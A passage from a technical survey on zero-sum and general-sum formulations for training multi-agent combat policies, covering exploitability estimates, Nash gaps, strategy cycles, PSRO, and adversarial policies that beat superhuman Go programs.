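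In the three-against-three MAgent Battle, the main policy learned to wait for the enemy to approach and then attack with all three agents together. Xu and colleagues estimated exploitability by training challengers and averaged the results over three runs.

| Method | Estimated exploitability | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 28.7 | 782 |
| Fictitious self-play | 21.2 | 1627 |
| PSRO | 22.5 | 1544 |
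| Fictitious Cross-Play | 10.6 | 1832 |

Fictitious Cross-Play is clearly the best of these methods, but the challengers still found a weakness worth about one kill, for which a team earns 10. Its opponents could also sometimes force a draw by refusing to approach. PSRO's figure is about nine times as high as in Liu and colleagues' battle of the same size, but the two papers' estimates are not comparable because they used different versions of PSRO and different challengers.

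AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019, combined self-play with a population of policies called the league. McAleer and colleagues describe its training as somewhat similar to PSRO. Its final output was an equilibrium mixture of the population. One program controlled the whole army, so AlphaStar did not have to learn coordination between separate teammates.

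Xu and colleagues also applied Fictitious Cross-Play to football with eleven players on each side, a game too complex for them to estimate exploitability. The resulting team won more than 94% of its games against both the hardest built-in AI and Tikick, a program that had learned partly by imitation, and outscored each by at least 2.7 goals per game on average. It had not trained against the built-in AI, yet it did about as well against it as policies trained specifically to beat it.

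## Why the zero-sum formulation is used, and objections to it

Supporters of the zero-sum model can point to a guaranteed minimum expected payoff against every opponent, a fixed target for learners, a supply of well-matched opponents, and a way to evaluate a policy without choosing test opponents. Each advantage depends on premises that can fail in combat. OpenAI Five also beat the world champions at Dota 2 without anyone computing an equilibrium, so designers may question what the model adds.

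### A guarantee against every opponent

Blue usually does not know Red's policy in advance, and Red may have studied Blue's. If Blue plays a minimax policy, its expected reward cannot fall below the value of the game, whatever Red does. This holds even if Red's real aims are not opposed to Blue's, because the guarantee depends only on Blue's rewards. If the game is zero-sum, a competent Red also wants to hold Blue to that value and is able to, so Blue should not expect more. The guarantee covers only the actions in the model, so a policy trained in a simulator without jamming may fail against an enemy that jams.

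The price of this safety is a missed chance against weak opponents, such as the Red commander who shields target 1 with probability 0.6. Suppose Red keeps this habit with probability $c$ and otherwise predicts Blue's target every time. Always firing at target 2, which earns 0.488 against the habit, is better than the minimax policy's 0.323 only if

$$0.488c - 0.909(1-c) > 0.323,$$

which requires $c$ to be above 0.88. Blue could also lean slightly towards target 2. Firing at it 60% of the time raises Blue's value by 0.035 if Red keeps its habit, but lowers the guarantee by 0.186.

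The objection is more serious for agents without a shared random signal. The highest payoff they can guarantee is $-0.189$, and the policy that guarantees it earns no more than that against the biased Red. Without a signal, they can still both fire at target 2 every time, which still earns 0.488 against that opponent. For them, exploiting the habit is already better when $c$ is above 0.52.

Learning an enemy's habits takes time. Blue would need to see about 100 of Red's choices to tell a 60% habit from an even split with reasonable confidence. That would take more than 70 toy battles, and Red would have to keep the same habit throughout. A cautious team can start with the minimax policy and depart from it as evidence accumulates.

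### A fixed target while opponents change

When both teams are learning, the policy that beats the current opponent changes with every update. The equilibria of the game depend only on its rules, so they do not change during training. If a single commander chooses each team's policy, the zero-sum formulation has another advantage: any Blue equilibrium policy forms an equilibrium with any Red equilibrium policy. Blue therefore does not need to know which equilibrium Red has chosen, whereas two drivers meeting at a crossing must settle on the same equilibrium about who goes first. Teammates who choose their policies separately lose this advantage, because their equilibria can have different values.

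Many combat experiments, including BiCNet's, keep the enemy's policy fixed, so the learned policies aren't trained to withstand an enemy that adapts. Becker and Sunberg call policies trained against fixed opponents fragile, because the opponents often have a strong incentive to change what they do. In a zero-sum game, the trained agent loses exactly what its opponents gain by changing.

This criticism applies more to the experiments than to the model, and the model helps in interpreting their results. A team does at least as well against any one opponent as against the opponent hardest for it to beat. BiCNet's 92% win rate with five Marines against five is therefore an upper limit on the win rate it can guarantee against every opponent, and the experiment gives no lower limit. Training against a frozen enemy can still be one step of a method that aims at an equilibrium, as in PSRO.

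### Opponents of rising difficulty

A beginner who plays only against an expert loses nearly every game and learns little from the results. Self-play provides a closer match at every stage, so nobody has to write a series of increasingly strong opponents by hand. If the two sides have different forces, training both serves the same purpose.

Whether a match is at the right difficulty for the learner can depend on the map as well as the opponent, so the opponent and map that look most useful separately may not be the most useful pair. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a training method for two-player zero-sum games. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, stores the maps on which the learner seems to have the most room for improvement.

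All this assumes that a policy is better if it beats the latest opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always plays rock can beat its current self by switching to paper, then beat paper by switching to scissors, and then beat scissors by switching back to rock. Each update wins every game against the previous version, but after three updates the learner is back where it started, and at every stage an opponent could have beaten it every time. Commanders in the toy battle can cycle through policies in the same way if those policies are deterministic.

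Elo ratings cannot reveal a cycle like the one in rock, paper, scissors. They give each player a number and predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. If rock, paper and scissors play one another equally often, all three get the same rating, which predicts even matches although one side always wins. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) finds that winning probabilities can be intransitive in a subtler way even when players choose only between rock and scissors. Suppose one player always chooses rock, a second chooses each half the time, and a third always chooses scissors. Counting a draw as half a win, the first scores 75% against the second, and the second scores 75% against the third. Ratings that fit these results predict that the first player will score 90% against the third, but the first player actually scores 100%.

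### How common the cycles are

Long games contain enormous cycles of policies. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that a game has a cycle of at least $2^n$ policies if each player can send the other $n$ bits through its moves while both can still win or lose. In the proof, each policy first encodes its own number in its moves. It then decodes the opponent's number, looks up in a table which of the two should win, and plays accordingly. The paper shows that $n$ is at least 1,000 for Go and at least 36,000 for ten minutes of a game like StarCraft.

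Policies that lose on purpose are of little practical interest, so Czarnecki and colleagues also looked for cycles among ordinary ones. They sampled about 1,000 policies per game, mostly by varying how far a search program looked ahead, though for StarCraft they used policies from AlphaStar's training. They grouped the policies by finding an equilibrium mixture, removing every policy in it, and repeating the process with the rest. A large group means that many styles of play counter one another at that level of skill. In all the real games they tested, the groups were largest at middling skill and smaller towards both ends, like a spinning top.

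Studies of human players found a similar shape. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, analysed samples from over a billion game records. They treated each rating band as one strategy and counted the rock-paper-scissors cycles through it. These cycles were most common at ratings of 1300 to 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) counted cycles in over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the most at average win rates between 40% and 60%.

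Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. Each three-policy cycle that includes a given policy must contain one opponent it beats and one that beats it, so the number of cycles cannot exceed its wins times its losses. With 100 opponents, the limit is 2,500 for a policy that beats 50 of them and 900 for one that beats 90. In the chess data, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that Elo predicts wherever two rating bands had no games against each other, and predicted results can never form a cycle. Very strong and very weak players have the fewest games, so this may have made cycles look rarer at both ends of the rating scale.

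The usual remedy is to train against a population of policies. Czarnecki and colleagues tested a simple version that repeatedly replaced the oldest policy in the population with the weakest one that beat the population on average. Training cycled when populations were small, but above a critical size it reached the best policy in almost all the real games. In the chess data, a population of 50 was enough. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to keep populations small by choosing each new policy for how well the enlarged population would represent the whole game. They report lower exploitability in fewer rounds than earlier versions of PSRO.

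Combat may be a harder case than chess. Blotto, in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one, was one of the games without the spinning-top shape. In Blotto, the groups kept growing with skill because better players have to mix more plans. The early models of air war, in which each side divides its aircraft among several tasks, look more like Blotto than chess.

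### Measuring a policy without a reference opponent

A win rate depends on who chose the opponents. The Nash gap depends only on the two policies and the rules. Let $V(\pi,\sigma)$ be Blue's expected discounted reward when Blue plays $\pi$ and Red plays $\sigma$. Adding what each team could gain by changing its policy gives

$$\Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\sigma) - V(\pi,\sigma)\Big] + \Big[V(\pi,\sigma) - \min_{\sigma'} V(\pi,\sigma')\Big] = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\sigma) - \min_{\sigma'} V(\pi,\sigma').$$

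The current result cancels out. If Blue's commander picks targets evenly and Red has its 60% habit, the gap is $0.488 - 0.323 = 0.165$, all of it due to Red's policy.

Both terms on the right require a best response, which is difficult to find in a large battle. The designer has to train an exploiter to search for one, and the exploiter may miss it, so its result is only a lower bound on exploitability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) estimates the exploitability of Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training a separate exploiter for each seat at the table. Against later versions of Solly, the exploiters' average reward fell to about 0.25 units per round. This drop may mean that Solly became harder to beat, or only that its weaknesses became harder for this kind of exploiter to find.

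*NashDreamer* (2026) uses a stricter protocol. It trains ten exploiters from different random starts and reports the best result instead of the average, which brings the lower bound closer to the true value. It also checks whether the exploiter does at least as well against the policy as the policy does against itself. If not, the search was too short. Liu and colleagues' negative estimates in MAgent Battle would have failed this kind of test. But picking the best of ten favours lucky results, so the winning exploiter should play a fresh set of games before anyone reports its score.

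A lower bound on exploitability is still useful because it can show that a policy is weak, as when an exploiter wins 97% of its games against it. But if an exploiter finds no weakness, that is little evidence that the policy is strong.

### Retraining one agent or the whole team

With teams, the designer must also decide how much of the opposing side to retrain. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which trains policies for thousands of agents, retrains a single agent while the others keep their existing policies. It trains three exploiters by different methods and uses the best one. This tests whether one agent could do better by changing only its own policy, which no agent can do in an agent-level Nash equilibrium.

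Such a test can miss a large weakness. In the toy battle's bad equilibrium, where both Blue agents always fire at the shielded target, retraining either one alone yields no improvement, while retraining both can raise Blue's value from $-0.909$ to 1. In a large team with a shared reward, a lone exploiter may have little effect. If the reward is the share of 100 agents that reach a target, one agent's own arrival changes it by one percentage point.

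To test a team against an organised enemy, the designer has to retrain every agent on the opposing team. That training can get stuck, as it does for the ten agents that train against a fixed team in Xu and colleagues' one-step game. The retrained opposing team can find joint attacks, but if it finds none, the reason may be its own poor coordination.

Samvelyan's MADRID method searches for situations that a trained team handles badly, instead of training a new opponent. For the football team TiZero, it divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and looks for situations in which TiZero does much worse than a reference policy would. This can show a designer where a team goes wrong, but it brings back the need for a reference policy.

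### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

The clearest evidence that a strong player can still be highly exploitable comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, which learned by self-play and was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They froze KataGo and trained an adversary on games against it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its moves but could not see the network's weights. A new adversary would have lost almost every game against the strongest KataGo, so they started with early versions and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

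The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A hand-written rule about passing stopped this attack.

Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. This adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the ring. The name "cyclic attack" refers to this ring, not to a cycle of strategies. KataGo usually predicts victory with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

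This adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. These results form a cycle at the very top of the skill range, where the spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles. One of the researchers, an expert player, also learned the attack from game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already introduced the first, which was to start a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine times between training an attacker and training a defender. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. They then trained or fine-tuned attackers against each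 defence.

| Defender | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
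| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker in the table was nearly harmless once the defender searched more deeply, and defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. But the defender with nine rounds of training, which could beat all the earlier attackers in its series, still lost to a new one that had used less than 5% as much computation. Finding attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

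Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a learner has little incentive to explore when its opponent reasons just as it does, though their experiments do not rule out a more general weakness of deep learning. They suggest PSRO as a possible remedy but did not test it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go may also be unusually vulnerable. In other ways, Go is an easier case than team combat, because each side has one player who sees the whole board, and the players take turns, so neither has to randomise. A team in combat can have the same blind spots and can also fail to coordinate, to hide its intentions or to interpret what it sees.

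### Cooperative and general-sum alternatives

If the enemy is a fixed program, training a cooperative team against it is simpler than using the zero-sum formulation and loses nothing. Every joint policy then has a single score, and laboratories can compare methods on the same task. However, the results may not carry over to an enemy that adapts.

Adding more scripted enemies helps only partly. If Red picks one target at random before each toy battle and shields it throughout, Blue's commander can earn 0.475 by starting at a random target and switching after every failure. Against a Red commander who knows this habit, the first attack still succeeds half the time, but Red can stop every later one. Blue's value then falls to 0.045, below the 0.323 it could have guaranteed.

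A general-sum model can include mutual destruction, retreat and fuel use, which a zero-sum model has to distort or leave out. If a single commander controls each team, an equilibrium is much harder to compute in a general-sum model than in a zero-sum one. If agents on both teams choose separately, computing an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in both models, so ease of computation is a much weaker reason to use a zero-sum model.

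Evaluating a policy also becomes harder in a general-sum game, because one side's gain from deviating need not be the other side's loss. In the earlier example of a costly fight, Blue gains 0.3 by giving up the position, which counts towards the Nash gap, but Red also gains 0.5. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) shows a related problem for policies that imitate expert players. Computing the smallest Nash gap such policies could have for a given imitation error is intractable in general two-player games, because it would reveal which actions an equilibrium uses.

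In a general-sum game, Blue can still compute a worst-case guarantee from its own rewards, but Red may not act as the worst case assumes. Suppose that fighting is worth $-0.4$ to Blue, and that withdrawing is worth $-0.1$ if Red lets Blue go and $-1$ if Red pursues. Under a minimax policy, Blue fights because Red might pursue. If Red would lose more than it gains by pursuing, a Red that cares about its own losses would let Blue go, and Blue would do better to withdraw.
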